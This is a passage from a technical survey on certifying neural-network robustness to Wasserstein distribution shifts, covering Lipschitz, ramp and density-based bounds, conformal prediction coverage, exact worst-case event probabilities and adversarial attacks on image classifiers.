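The function tanh(1000x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, so the Lipschitz bound at ρ = 0.005 is 5, although the output never changes by more than 2. The layer-wise score gives 2 tanh(2.5), or about 1.97. At ρ = 0.0001 the two bounds are nearly equal, with the score giving 0.0999 and the Lipschitz bound 0.1. The score is noticeably tighter only when the shift, magnified by the earlier layers, is large enough to saturate a later one.

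For a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the method gives no gain and returns the product of the layer norms times ρ, because every score in the chain is a straight line. In the running example, this bound is 2ρ. The layer rule also takes the worst case over all inputs, not only the nominal ones, so it loses the advantage that made the certificate nearly exact in that example.

Chu tested the layer-wise score on a network that predicts the shortest travel time to the centre of Madrid from a road junction's coordinates. The data were 1,000 random junctions, and the network had two layers of 16 tanh units, with absolute error as its loss. During training, Chu tracked the score, the Lipschitz bound and a gradient-based estimate, all at a radius of 0.001. All three rose as the training error fell, so the network became more sensitive as it became more accurate. The score stayed well below the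 Lipschitz bound and fluctuated less than the gradient-based estimate. At the two checkpoints with the lowest training and test errors, the score was also below the Lipschitz bound at every radius up to 0.001, and it flattened as the radius grew.

The ordering was certain in advance because the score of a tanh layer is always below its Lipschitz line. The experiment showed that the difference was substantial for a trained network at that radius. Chu did not compute the true worst case, so how far the score lies from it remains unknown. The setup also counted a one-unit change in a label, the recorded travel time, as a distance of only 0.0001. A radius of 0.001 therefore allows the recorded times to change by 10 units on average, and the certificate includes at least that much even if no coordinate moves.

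### Gradient approximations

Gradients at the nominal inputs are much cheaper to compute than any of these certificates. Bai, He and colleagues, in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, build on a 2021 theorem by Bartl and colleagues, which gives the worst case to first order in the radius. For a loss f and an order p above 1,

$$\sup_{W_p(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[f]=\mathbb E_P[f]+\rho\,\Big(\mathbb E_P\big[\|\nabla f\|_*^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}+o(\rho),$$

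where 1/p + 1/q = 1, ‖·‖_* is the norm that matches the ground distance, and o(ρ) is an error that shrinks faster than ρ. At order infinity the factor after ρ is the average length of the gradient, and at order 2 it is the root mean square. Bai and colleagues also give the shift that achieves this rate. Each input moves in its steepest direction, by a distance proportional to the (q − 1)-th power of its gradient's length. At order 2, an input with twice the gradient moves twice as far.

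The factor is never larger than L and may be much smaller, because it averages the slope over the nominal inputs instead of taking the maximum. But without its error term, the formula is not an upper bound. For ReLU(x − 1) with a point mass at 0, it gives no change because the gradient is 0, while the true maximum rise at order 2 is ρ²/4. The formula can also overestimate the rise. In the running example at order infinity, it gives 0.005, while the true maximum is 0.0049875.

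At order 1 the corresponding formula multiplies ρ by the largest gradient among the nominal inputs, and it can fail however small the radius is, for the same reason as a local Lipschitz constant: a little mass can jump to a distant steep region. The table compares the methods at order 1 with ρ = 0.005:

| Function and nominal inputs | Lρ | Concave certificate | Exact worst case | Gradient estimate |
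|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, uniform on 0 to 1, rise | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| f, uniform on 2 to 3, fall | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.002498 | 0 |
| h, point mass at 2, rise | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| h, point mass at 2, fall | 0.005 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 | 0.0025 |
| ReLU(x − 1), point mass at 0, rise | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |

Bai and colleagues plot the approximation against the adversarial loss of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one for order-infinity shifts of up to 10/255 per pixel value and one for order-2 shifts of Euclidean size up to 10/16. They acknowledge that the exact worst case cannot be found for expressive networks. Any such comparison therefore has to rely on the strongest attack available, which may fall short of the worst case.

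For a smooth network and any order from 2 upwards, an explicit error term turns the approximation into a guarantee. Suppose the gradient of f has Lipschitz constant M in the Euclidean norm. Then f(y) exceeds its linear approximation at x by at most M/2 times the squared distance from x to y. Averaging over a coupling and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the linear part gives

$$\mathbb E_Q[f]-\mathbb E_P[f]\le\rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_P\big[\|\nabla f\|^2\big]}+\frac{M\rho^2}{2}.$$

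For tanh(x) with a point mass at 3, the gradient is about 0.0099 and M is about 0.77. At ρ = 0.005 the bound is 0.000059, while Lρ is 0.005. This bound requires a second certified constant, M, which is also hard to bound tightly for a deep network. M does not exist for ReLU networks, because their gradients jump. The argument fails at order 1, because a bound on the average move does not limit the average squared move.

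## Why event probabilities can jump, and how a ramp repairs the bound

The probability of an event is the average of an indicator, and in general no bound proportional to ρ holds for indicators. Suppose the nominal distribution puts all its mass on the input 0.9 − ρ. The two-unit network of the running example then always outputs 0.9 − ρ, so an output of at least 0.9 has probability 0. Raising the input by ρ makes the output 0.9, and the probability becomes 1. The two distributions are ρ apart in Wasserstein distance of every order, including infinity, and the mean output rises by only ρ. The example works for every positive ρ, so an arbitrarily small shift can move the probability from 0 to 1.

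A small Lipschitz constant for the network does not prevent this jump. If f(x) = Lx for any L > 0 and all the nominal mass is at the input t/L − ρ, a shift of ρ again raises the probability of reaching t from 0 to 1. Rescaling the outputs and the threshold to make L smaller does not help either, because the same input shifts still trigger the event.

The same jump occurs wherever a program branches on a network's output. A car might brake when its network estimates the gap ahead at less than 10 metres. Estimates of 9.99 and 10.01 metres are nearly the same, but the car brakes only for the first, and the outcomes may be very different.

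In all these examples, much of the nominal probability lies just short of the threshold. If we know how much lies there, we can bound the change in the event's probability. Three such bounds follow, and none requires changing the network.

### Threshold slack

The first bound compares the event under Q with an easier event under P, in which the output only has to reach t − w for some slack w > 0. Take a coupling (X, Y) of P and Q and suppose f(Y) ≥ t. Either f(X) was already at least t − w, or the move from X to Y raised the output by more than w. In the second case the move was longer than w/L. By Markov's inequality, the share of moves longer than w/L is at most their average length divided by w/L. Therefore

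$$Q(f\ge t)\le P(f\ge t-w)+\frac{L\rho}{w}.$$

The inequality holds for every w, so we can choose the w that minimizes the right-hand side. In the running example, P(f ≥ 0.9 − w) is 0.1 + w, so the right-hand side is 0.1 + w + 0.005/w. This is smallest at w = √0.005, or about 0.071, where the bound is about 0.241, compared with a nominal probability of 0.1.

For a ball of order p, applying Markov's inequality to the p-th power of the distance replaces the last term by (Lρ/w)^p. At order infinity no input moves farther than ρ, so a slack of Lρ covers every case and the last term disappears:

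$$Q(f\ge t)\le P(f\ge t-L\rho).$$

This gives 0.105 in the running example. The opening counterexample is consistent with this bound, because all of the nominal mass meets the lowered threshold and the right-hand side is 1.

Slack works best when the nominal outputs stay away from the threshold. If none of them comes within w of t, the first term is zero and the event has probability at most Lρ/w at order 1, which is proportional to ρ, and at most (Lρ/w)² at order 2. With L = 1, ρ = 0.005 and w = 0.5, these bounds are 1% and 0.01%.

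For very rare events, the shift can matter far more than the nominal probability. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, studied quantities such as insurance losses, whose chance of exceeding x falls only as a power of x. They proved that, for any power above 1, the worst-case chance over an order-1 ball of radius ρ behaves like ρ/x for large x. If the nominal chance is 1/x³ and ρ is 0.005, the chance of exceeding 1,000 is one in a billion under P and about five in a million in the worst case.

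### The ramp

Slack counts every nominal output between t − w and t as if it triggered the event. A ramp counts such an output only in part, depending on how close to t it lies. Let r(s) be 0 for s ≤ t − w, rise linearly to 1 at s = t, and stay at 1 above. The ramp is never below the indicator. Its slope is at most 1/w, so r(f(x)) has Lipschitz constant L/w, and the bound on expected outputs applies to it:

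$$Q(f\ge t)\le\mathbb E_Q[r(f)]\le\mathbb E_P[r(f)]+\frac{L\rho}{w}.$$

For the same w, this bound is never worse than the slack bound at order 1, because the ramp is at most 1 above t − w and 0 below it.

In the running example, outputs in the ramp's range count for half on average, so the right-hand side is 0.1 + w/2 + 0.005/w. The best width is 0.1, which gives a bound of 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.2. If we certify L by multiplying the layer norms, we get L = 2 instead of 1. The best width is then about 0.141 and the bound about 0.241. This equals the slack bound for L = 1, because when outputs are evenly spread, slack raises the bound as much as doubling L does.

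A ramp that starts at the threshold and reaches 1 at t + w is never above the indicator, so it bounds the probability from below:

$$Q(f\ge t)\ge\mathbb E_P[r(f-w)]-\frac{L\rho}{w}.$$

With w = 0.1, the lower bound in the running example is 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. For an alarm that sounds on 10% of nominal inputs, this bound cannot rule out a shift under which the alarm never sounds.

The ramp is flat outside the range from t − w to t, so the slope of f matters only at inputs whose output falls in that range. If the input space is convex, as a box of pixel values is, we can replace L with a constant that bounds the slope at all of those inputs. This gives a much better bound for a network that is steep only where its output is far from the threshold, but proving the constant requires searching an irregular set of inputs.

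In a classifier, a wrong class k′ overtakes the correct class k when the score gap between them reaches zero, so the gap takes the place of f, with constant √2·L. A ramp that depends on an input's distance from the event, instead of on f, can be tighter. Xie (2020) derives one for linear constraints in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, using the duality theorem of Blanchet and Murthy.

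### The square-root bound

When the nominal outputs have a density, the best width has a simple formula. Suppose the density of f(X) under P is at most C near the threshold. The outputs between t − w and t then add at most Cw/2 to the ramp's average, so the probability of the event rises by at most

$$\frac{Cw}{2}+\frac{L\rho}{w}.$$

The best width is √(2Lρ/C), which makes the two terms equal. The same argument with the lower ramp covers a fall in the probability, and together they give

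$$\big|Q(f\ge t)-P(f\ge t)\big|\le\sqrt{2CL\rho}.$$

Only the nominal outputs need a density, so the shifted distribution can be anything in the ball, including a point mass. The density bound has to hold only within √(2Lρ/C) of the threshold, which is between 0.8 and 1 in the running example. In that example, C = 1 and the event probability changes by at most √0.01 = 0.1.

This inequality is a known relation between the Kolmogorov distance and W₁. The Kolmogorov distance between two distributions on the real line is the largest difference between their cumulative distribution functions. Ross (2011) proves in *Fundamentals of Stein's method* that it is at most √(2CW₁) when one of the distributions has a density of at most C. The proof uses a ramp whose width balances the same two terms. Since f(P) and f(Q) are at most Lρ apart in W₁, the inequality gives the square-root bound at every threshold.

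The change in an event probability can therefore be much larger than the change in the mean:

| Lρ | Largest change in the mean output | Bound on the change in an event probability, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

Reducing the bound on the change in the event's probability tenfold requires a radius or a Lipschitz constant a hundred times smaller. The square root arises because the outputs nearest the threshold need to move only a short distance to cross it. In the running example, raising the inputs between 0.9 − s and 0.9 to 0.9 moves a share s of the mass by s/2 on average, which gives a Wasserstein distance of s²/2. A radius of ρ therefore allows s = √(2ρ), which is 0.1 for ρ = 0.005.

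A shift that isn't aimed at the threshold usually changes the probability much less. Raising every input by 0.005 takes the probability from 0.1 to 0.105. Gaunt and Li (2022) note in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* that the inequality typically gives too slow a rate in applications. Their example is the central limit theorem, by which a suitably scaled sum of n independent variables approaches a normal distribution. With finite third moments, the Wasserstein and Kolmogorov distances both shrink at least as fast as 1/√n, but inserting the Wasserstein rate into the inequality gives only n^(−1/4) for the Kolmogorov distance.

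Higher orders make long moves more expensive, and the bound improves. If f(Y) ≥ t, the move from X to Y must close the gap m between f(X) and t, so m ≤ L d(X, Y). It follows that

$$1\le\max\Big(0,\,1-\Big(\frac mw\Big)^p\Big)+\Big(\frac{L\,d(X,Y)}{w}\Big)^p.$$

The first term on the right is a curved ramp. Averaging over the coupling, using the density bound and choosing the best w limits the change to

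$$\big((p+1)(CL\rho)^p\big)^{1/(p+1)}.$$

For p = 1 this is the square-root bound, and as p grows it approaches CLρ, which is proportional to the radius. The running example gives these upper bounds on an event with nominal probability 0.1:

| Wasserstein order | Threshold slack | Ramp (curved above order 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.241 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.155 | 0.142 |
| 4 | 0.124 | 0.120 |
| ∞ | 0.105 | 0.105 |

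### Where the density condition fails

ReLU networks often have flat regions. A flat region that contains nominal inputs puts positive probability on a single output value, so no finite C exists at that value. Suppose the nominal inputs of the running example are uniform from 0 to 2. Half of them lie where the network is flat, so the output is exactly 1 with probability 1/2. The density at other output values is 1/2, and the square-root bound still works at a threshold such as 0.5.

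At a threshold of exactly 1, the lower bound is uninformative. No output exceeds 1, so a ramp that starts there has a nominal average of 0 and cannot rule out a fall in the event's probability from 1/2 to 0. For ρ = 0.005, the true probability cannot fall below about 0.43, because most of the inputs in the flat region lie far from its edge at x = 1. Slack and the ramp don't account for that distance because they use only the outputs.

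Smooth networks can violate the condition too. If f(x) = 1 − x² and the inputs are spread evenly around 0, the outputs pile up near the maximum, and their density grows like 1/√(1 − s) as s approaches 1. Gaunt and Li extend the inequality to such cases. If the density near a point grows no faster than the distance to that point raised to the power −a, with a between 0 and 1, their bound for small W₁ is proportional to

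$$W_1^{(1-a)/(2-a)}.$$

In the example, a = 1/2, so the exponent falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the density grows like a logarithm, the exponent stays at 1/2, but the bound gains a logarithmic factor.

Strictly speaking, a network that reads digital images never has an output density. Each pixel takes one of 256 values, so there are finitely many images and finitely many outputs. A weaker condition is enough. Suppose that for every s up to the ramp's width, the nominal probability of an output between t − s and t is at most β + Cs, where β allows for small lumps of probability. Averaging this over the ramp gives

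$$Q(f\ge t)\le P(f\ge t)+\beta+\sqrt{2CL\rho}.$$

### Certifying the density

Bounding the output density requires a proof that the output changes fast enough, whereas a certified L only limits how fast it can change. For a one-dimensional input with density p, the output density at s is the sum of p(x)/|f′(x)| over all x where f(x) = s. In higher dimensions, the sum becomes an integral over the surface f(x) = s, and the length of the gradient replaces |f′(x)|. In both cases, the density is large where the network is nearly flat.

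One way to bound the output density is to use a single input variable. Suppose that f increases with this variable at a rate of at least m, whatever the values of the others, and that the variable's density, given the others, is at most c. For the output to fall in an interval of length s, the variable must then lie in an interval of length at most s/m, which has probability at most cs/m. The output density is therefore at most C = c/m. For example, if a network's estimate of a car's stopping distance rises by at least 0.5 m for each extra km/h of speed, and the density of speeds, given the other inputs, is at most 0.1 per km/h, then C is 0.2 per metre.

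Proving the rate m for an ordinary network is hard because bounds on its partial derivatives over a box of inputs usually include zero, in which case the argument fails. For a small ReLU network, one can list the linear regions and add up their contributions to the density, but the number of regions soon becomes too large.

Sampling avoids the problem because the ramp bound does not involve C. It requires only the nominal average of r(f), a quantity between 0 and 1. If the ramp width is fixed in advance and the average is estimated from 100,000 independent nominal inputs, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 99% confidence that the true average exceeds the sample average by at most 0.005. The density is useful mainly for predicting how the bound will scale before collecting data. Adding random noise to the threshold or the input would smooth the jump, but it changes the system.

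### Branches inside a program

The repair extends to whole programs if we can bound the disagreement between branches. Let a program return g₁(x) if f(x) ≥ t and g₀(x) otherwise. Suppose g₀ and g₁ both have Lipschitz constant G and any two results are at most D apart. For a coupled pair of inputs, the results differ by at most G times the distance between the inputs if both take the same branch, and by at most D otherwise.

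Two coupled inputs can take different branches only if the output moves across the threshold. The ramp argument, applied on both sides of t, shows that this happens with probability at most 2√(CLρ) when C bounds the density on both sides. The results of the program therefore satisfy

$$W_1\le G\rho+2D\sqrt{CL\rho}.$$

In the running example, the probability of taking different branches is at most 0.141. This bound is larger than the 0.1 bound on the change in the event's probability because crossings in both directions add to the probability of taking different branches, but partly cancel in the change.

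This gives a finite radius for the next stage of a chain, where the basic calculus of Aguirre and colleagues gave an infinite one. Repeated branching still loosens the bound. A second branch takes the square root of a bound that already contains a square root, so the final bound grows with the fourth root of ρ.

### Coverage in conformal prediction

Researchers have recently used all three repairs in conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that should contain the true one with a chosen probability 1 − α, such as 90%. A score measures how poorly a candidate answer fits the input, for instance the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to it. The method uses labelled calibration data to find a threshold q such that about 90% of the true answers have scores of at most q. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is at most q.

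Coverage, the probability that the set contains the true answer, is thus the probability that a score stays below a threshold. If new examples follow the same distribution as the calibration data, coverage is at least 1 − α on average over calibration sets. After a shift, coverage can jump like any other event probability.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, consider shifts in which a share η of the examples may change arbitrarily and the rest move by at most ε. If the score has Lipschitz constant k, the coverage after the shift is at least

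$$F(q-k\varepsilon)-\eta,$$

where F(s) is the nominal probability of a score of at most s. This is threshold slack with the two kinds of change kept apart. By Markov's inequality, every distribution in an order-1 ball of radius ρ satisfies their condition with η = ρ/ε, for any choice of ε. To restore the coverage, they compute the threshold for the level 1 − α + η and then add kε. At order infinity η is zero and only the added kε remains. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) likewise adds the order-infinity radius to the threshold, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the two-part correction to safe planning.

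Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method at a target of 90% over 30 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. On handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (ImageNet), they added uniform noise of up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 to every normalised pixel value and replaced 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the labels with a neighbouring label. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the shift grew, while the corrected sets kept valid coverage throughout. The researchers set the constant k to 2 by hand because an estimated global constant was too loose. Since k was not certified, the experiments support the form of the correction but don't prove coverage for these networks.

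They also used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which the test images come from cameras at new locations. Sets with about 7 of the 182 possible classes reached 90% coverage. The researchers chose ε and η based on coverage on the shifted test images, which is impossible before deployment. They leave estimating them automatically to later work.

#### Density-based bounds

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies Ross's inequality to the scores. The gap in coverage is at most √(2CW₁), where C bounds the density of the calibration scores and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of calibration and test scores. They split W₁ into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in the relation between inputs and targets. Their method reduces the first part by reweighting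 the calibration data and the second by adding a penalty to the training loss.

They tested it on six regression datasets about aerofoil noise, traffic speed and the spread of epidemics, with ten samples of each and α from 0.1 to 0.9. The test data were unknown mixtures of the training distributions. The method reduced the coverage gap to 3.2%, and its prediction sets were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method. Ordinary conformal prediction gave even smaller sets. Across test sets, the Wasserstein distance between scores tracked the average coverage gap with rank correlations from 0.57 to 0.90, and tracked it better than total variation did on five of the six datasets.

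The 3.2% was measured and is not guaranteed. Xu and colleagues assume a density bound without certifying one. They also bound the first part of W₁ by the shift in the inputs times the Lipschitz constant of the prediction error as a function of the input. That constant depends on the unknown true relation as well as on the network, so analyzing the weights alone cannot certify it. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) extends this kind of bound to coverage for individual inputs and also relies on a density bound.

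Averaging the coverage gap over all levels α removes the square root from the bound. Correia and Louizos (2025) prove in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that the average gap is at most CW₁. Choosing a level at random puts the threshold at a random calibration score, so the average weights the distance between the two cumulative distribution functions by the density of the calibration scores. That density is at most C, and the area between the functions is W₁. With C = 1 and W₁ = 0.005, the average gap is at most 0.005, while the gap at one chosen level may be 0.1. The bound on the average therefore doesn't guarantee coverage for a user who needs a particular level, such as 90%.

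Correia and Louizos estimate the density by placing a small Gaussian bump on each calibration score and summing the bumps. The estimated density always has a finite peak, even when a single value of the true score has positive probability and no finite C exists. The estimate helps them choose weights for the calibration data, but it does not certify the bound.

#### A ramp for unlabelled data

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use a ramp where new images arrive without labels. The simplest remedy is to calibrate on the new images and treat the classifier's own predictions as labels. This loses coverage when the predictions are wrong, that is, when the correct class does not have the highest score. They bound the probability of an error by the average of a ramp of width 1 in the margin between the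 correct class and its best rival. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L and the shift within each class has size at most ρ, the coverage on the new images is at least

$$1-\alpha-(\text{average ramp on the old images})-L\rho.$$

For a coverage target of 80%, an average ramp of 0.1 and Lρ = 0.05, the guaranteed coverage is 65%. When calibration uses the old labelled images and the Wasserstein shift is of order infinity, coverage provably changes by at most CLρ, the linear limit of the density bound.

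Since sets calibrated on the classifier's own labels contain at most one class, barring ties, their coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy. Siahkali and colleagues therefore replace the label with a random one wherever the classifier is uncertain, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. They trained classifiers on ordinary images and tested them on images with altered appearance and added noise, averaging over five runs. At the strongest shift in their results, with a target of 80%, they found:

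| Images | Coverage, old calibration | Coverage, random labels where uncertain | Average set size, random labels | Average set size, true new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 23.9% | 52.5% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30.0% | 78.4% | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.0% | 86.1% | 24.6 | 17.1 |

The last column shows the set sizes needed when calibration uses the true labels of the new images, which brings coverage close to 80%. Using random labels recovered much of the lost coverage, but coverage exceeded the target on CIFAR-100 and fell far short of it on MNIST. The procedure does not use L or ρ, which appear only in the guarantees.

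*CalPro* (2026), a paper on protein structure prediction, calls coverage arguments based on Lipschitz constants and Wasserstein distances vacuous for deep networks. The numbers for ordinary classifiers support this. For the margin of the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues examined, L is at least 146. With a ramp of width 1, a shift of just 0.0055 makes Lρ equal to 0.8 and reduces an 80% guarantee to zero. A ramp of width 10, about the size of that network's margin, allows shifts at most ten times as large. Spread evenly over the image, such a shift still changes each pixel by less than one brightness step. The objection is weaker for networks built to have Lipschitz constant 1, provided most of their nominal outputs are well away from the threshold.

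## The exact worst-case probability of an event

Every ramp gives a valid bound on an event's probability, and the best ramp gives the exact worst case if it measures distance between inputs instead of differences in output. Blanchet and Murthy derive this from their duality theorem. Let A be the set of inputs that trigger the event, and let d(x, A) be the shortest distance from x to A, which is 0 inside A. If A is closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary, then

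$$\sup_{W_1(P,Q)\le\rho}Q(A)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big(\lambda\rho+\mathbb E_P\big[\max\big(0,\,1-\lambda\,d(X,A)\big)\big]\Big).$$

The right side is the general dual with the indicator of A in place of f. For mass at x, the dual maximizes the indicator at y minus the penalty λd(x, y) over all y. Moving the mass to the nearest point of A yields 1 − λd(x, A). Leaving it in place outside A yields 0, and moving it to another point outside A yields less. The maximum is therefore the larger of 0 and 1 − λd(x, A).

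As a function of x, this is a ramp that reaches 0 at distance 1/λ from A. Its slope is λ, so the bound on expected outputs adds λρ, and minimising over λ gives the ramp width with the smallest bound.

### Spending the budget

Every unit of mass that reaches A adds the same amount to the event's probability, however far it has travelled. The worst shift therefore starts with the inputs nearest to A and works outwards until the average distance moved reaches ρ. Suppose it stops at distance u, and no point masses lie at exactly that distance. Then u solves

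$$\mathbb E_P\big[d(X,A)\,\mathbf 1\{d(X,A)\le u\}\big]=\rho,$$

and the worst-case probability is P(d(X, A) ≤ u). To check that no other shift does better, put λ = 1/u into the formula. The average of the ramp is P(d(X, A) ≤ u) − ρ/u, and adding λρ = ρ/u leaves P(d(X, A) ≤ u). Every λ gives an upper bound and this shift reaches one of them, so both are optimal.

The worst-case probability of A is thus the nominal probability of a larger event, which contains every input within u of A. If the radius is large enough to move all inputs into A, the best λ is 0 and the worst-case probability is 1.

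In the running example, A contains the inputs from 0.9 upwards. As with the square-root bound, a radius of 0.005 is just enough to move the inputs within u = 0.1 of 0.9 into A. The best λ is 10, and the formula gives 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2, which is also the nominal probability that an input is at least 0.8. The ramp bound of 0.2 was therefore exact.

For a ball of finite order p, the same argument works with d^p and ρ^p in place of d and ρ. At order 2, moving all the probability within distance u of the event into it gives a mean squared distance moved of u³/3, which must equal 0.005². This gives u = 0.042 and a worst case of 0.142, which matches the bound from the curved ramp, so that bound was exact too.

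The smallest probability of A is one minus the largest probability of its complement. The complement of a closed set is open, but for any positive radius at finite order, its worst-case probability is the same as if it included its boundary, though shifts may approach that value without reaching it. In the running example, lowering every input above 0.9 to 0.9 has a transport cost of exactly 0.005. The alarm that sounds on 10% of nominal inputs can therefore sound on any share from almost none to 20% after a shift within the radius.

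When P consists of data points, the budget usually runs out partway through moving one of them. Blanchet and Murthy then move only a fraction of that point's mass. Suppose there are five equally weighted inputs, one in A and the others at distances 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.3 from A, with ρ = 0.01. Moving the two nearest outside points into A uses 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.006 of the budget. Moving the third outside point would take another 0.01, but only 0.004 is left, enough for 40% of its mass. The worst-case probability is therefore 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.68. The enlarged event has a nominal probability of 0.6 without the third outside point and 0.8 with it, so neither version gives the worst-case probability.

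### Chance constraints

Planners often use chance constraints, which require a bad event, such as demand exceeding supply, to have probability at most ε. The robust version must hold for every distribution in the Wasserstein ball. The greedy shift shows that it holds exactly when moving the nearest share ε of the nominal mass into the unsafe set requires a Wasserstein shift of at least ρ. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) obtains its exact reformulation from this test by sorting the data points by their distance from the unsafe set. Xie writes the condition in terms of conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst share of outcomes. The average distance from the unsafe set over the nearest share ε of the samples must be at least ρ/ε.

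Suppose an operator of the two-unit network wants the alarm to sound on at most 15% of inputs after any shift within radius 0.005. Under P alone, a threshold of 0.85 would meet this limit. The worst shift adds 10 percentage points, so the threshold must be 0.95, where the alarm sounds on 5% of inputs under P.

Checking one decision requires only a sorted list of distances. Finding the best decision is harder because the distances and their order change with the decision. Xie cites a proof that the problem is strongly NP-hard and rewrites it as a mixed-integer program with one extra binary variable per sample. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) also uses mixed-integer programs.

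These papers treat linear constraints, for which the distance from a safe input x to the unsafe set has a formula. If x is safe exactly when a·x ≤ b, that distance is (b − a·x)/‖a‖_*, where ‖a‖_* is the Lipschitz constant of a·x.

### The bound from a certified constant

For a neural network, computing d(x, A) means finding the nearest input that triggers the event, which is as hard as finding the best possible adversarial attack. A certified constant gives a lower bound on this distance. Let m(x) be the margin, equal to t − f(x) when the output is below t and to 0 otherwise. The Lipschitz condition gives d(x, A) ≥ m(x)/L. Understating a distance can only raise the ramp, and therefore

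$$\sup_{W_1(P,Q)\le\rho}Q(f\ge t)\le\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big(\lambda\rho+\mathbb E_P\Big[\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{\lambda\,m(X)}{L}\Big)\Big]\Big).$$

With w = L/λ, this is the output ramp at its best width. The greedy shift also solves this problem, so there is no need to search over widths. It raises the nominal outputs to the threshold in order of margin, nearest first, within a budget of Lρ.

Suppose P consists of 1,000 inputs, L = 2 and ρ = 0.005, so the budget is Lρ = 0.01. Thirty outputs have already reached the threshold, 50 have a margin of 0.1, and the rest have a margin of 0.5. Raising the 50 to the threshold uses 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 of the budget. The remaining 0.005 is enough to raise another 1% of the mass by 0.5. The event therefore has probability at most 3% + 5% + 1% = 9% after any shift in the ball.

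The calculation uses neither input distances nor a density bound. It gives the exact worst case over all output distributions within Lρ of the nominal one, but the network may be unable to produce the worst of these from any input distribution in the ball.

A bound based only on outputs can be very loose where the network is flat. In the running example, let the nominal inputs be uniform between −1 and 1, let the event be an output above 0, and let the budget ρ be 0.0025. The event occurs when x is above 0, so its nominal probability is 0.5. Moving all inputs between −u and 0 across 0 uses u²/4 of the budget, because the density is 1/2. The budget therefore reaches u = 0.1, and the true worst-case probability is 0.55. But every input below 0 has an output of exactly 0, so its margin is zero. If we measure only outputs, all of these inputs could cross without using any of the budget, so the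 bound is 1.

No method that uses only the nominal outputs and L can improve on this. If half the nominal mass were at 0 and the other half uniform between 0 and 1, the outputs would have the same distribution, but an arbitrarily small push would raise the event's probability to 1.

Values inside the network can supply the missing information. The output is above 0 exactly when x, the input to the first ReLU, is above 0. Using x as the margin, with Lipschitz constant 1, gives 0.55. More generally, any function g with a certified Lipschitz constant can replace f − t if g is at least 0 whenever the event occurs. When the network ends in a ReLU and the event is a positive output, the value just before that ReLU is a natural choice for g.

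### Classification error

A classifier's error rate is also an event probability. Suppose shifts change images but not their labels, and let A be the set of labelled images the network misclassifies. At order infinity, the worst-case error rate is essentially the share of samples that are already misclassified or have a misclassified image within distance ρ. Chu points out that this matches the standard definition of a robust classifier, and extends the definition to finite orders by requiring a low error rate over the whole Wasserstein ball.

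The concave certificate gives a sufficient condition for this. Let r be the smallest distance from a correctly classified sample to the decision boundary. Moving one sample by less than r never causes a new error, while moving it by r or slightly more can raise its error from 0 to 1. The growth function therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at r. The lowest concave curve above it rises in a straight line from the origin to height 1 at r and then stays flat. It follows that the error probability rises by at most

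$$\frac{\rho}{r},$$

and at order p by at most (ρ/r)^p. If no correctly classified sample lies within 0.1 of the boundary and ρ = 0.005, the error rises by at most 5 percentage points at order 1 and 0.25 at order 2.

At order 1, the certificate is exact until the shift has moved all the mass of the nearest sample. In the earlier five-point example, if A is the set of misclassified inputs, the nominal error is 0.2 and r is 0.01. For ρ = 0.001, the certificate and the exact answer both give a rise of 0.1. For ρ = 0.01, the certificate gives a rise of 1, while the exact rise is 0.48. Chu's lower bound, which allots the same budget to every sample, gives 0.35.

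The certificate treats every input as if it were as close to the boundary as the nearest one. With 10,000 test images, if one is nearer to the boundary than all the others, the certificate is exact only up to a rise of 0.01 percentage points. A single image almost on the boundary makes it useless. For a continuous P with mass right up to the boundary, r is 0 and the certificate takes its trivial value of 1. The exact worst case can then grow like the square root of the shift size, as it does in the running example. Sorting all the distances, or all the margins when only L is known, avoids the problem with little extra computation.

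### Attacks that follow the worst-case plan

Le and colleagues turn the greedy shift into an attack on image classifiers. For each correctly classified image, their program takes gradient steps towards a few rival classes until the predicted class changes. It then searches along the last step for the point where the change occurs, which gives an estimate of the image's distance from an error. Finally, it moves the images in order, starting with the smallest estimated distance, until the budget runs out, splitting the mass of the last one.

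They tested the attack on published networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The ground distance in the results below is the largest change to any pixel value. The radius is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, keeps every image within the radius, while the order-1 and order-2 attacks only have to respect it on average. The table gives each network's accuracy in percent:

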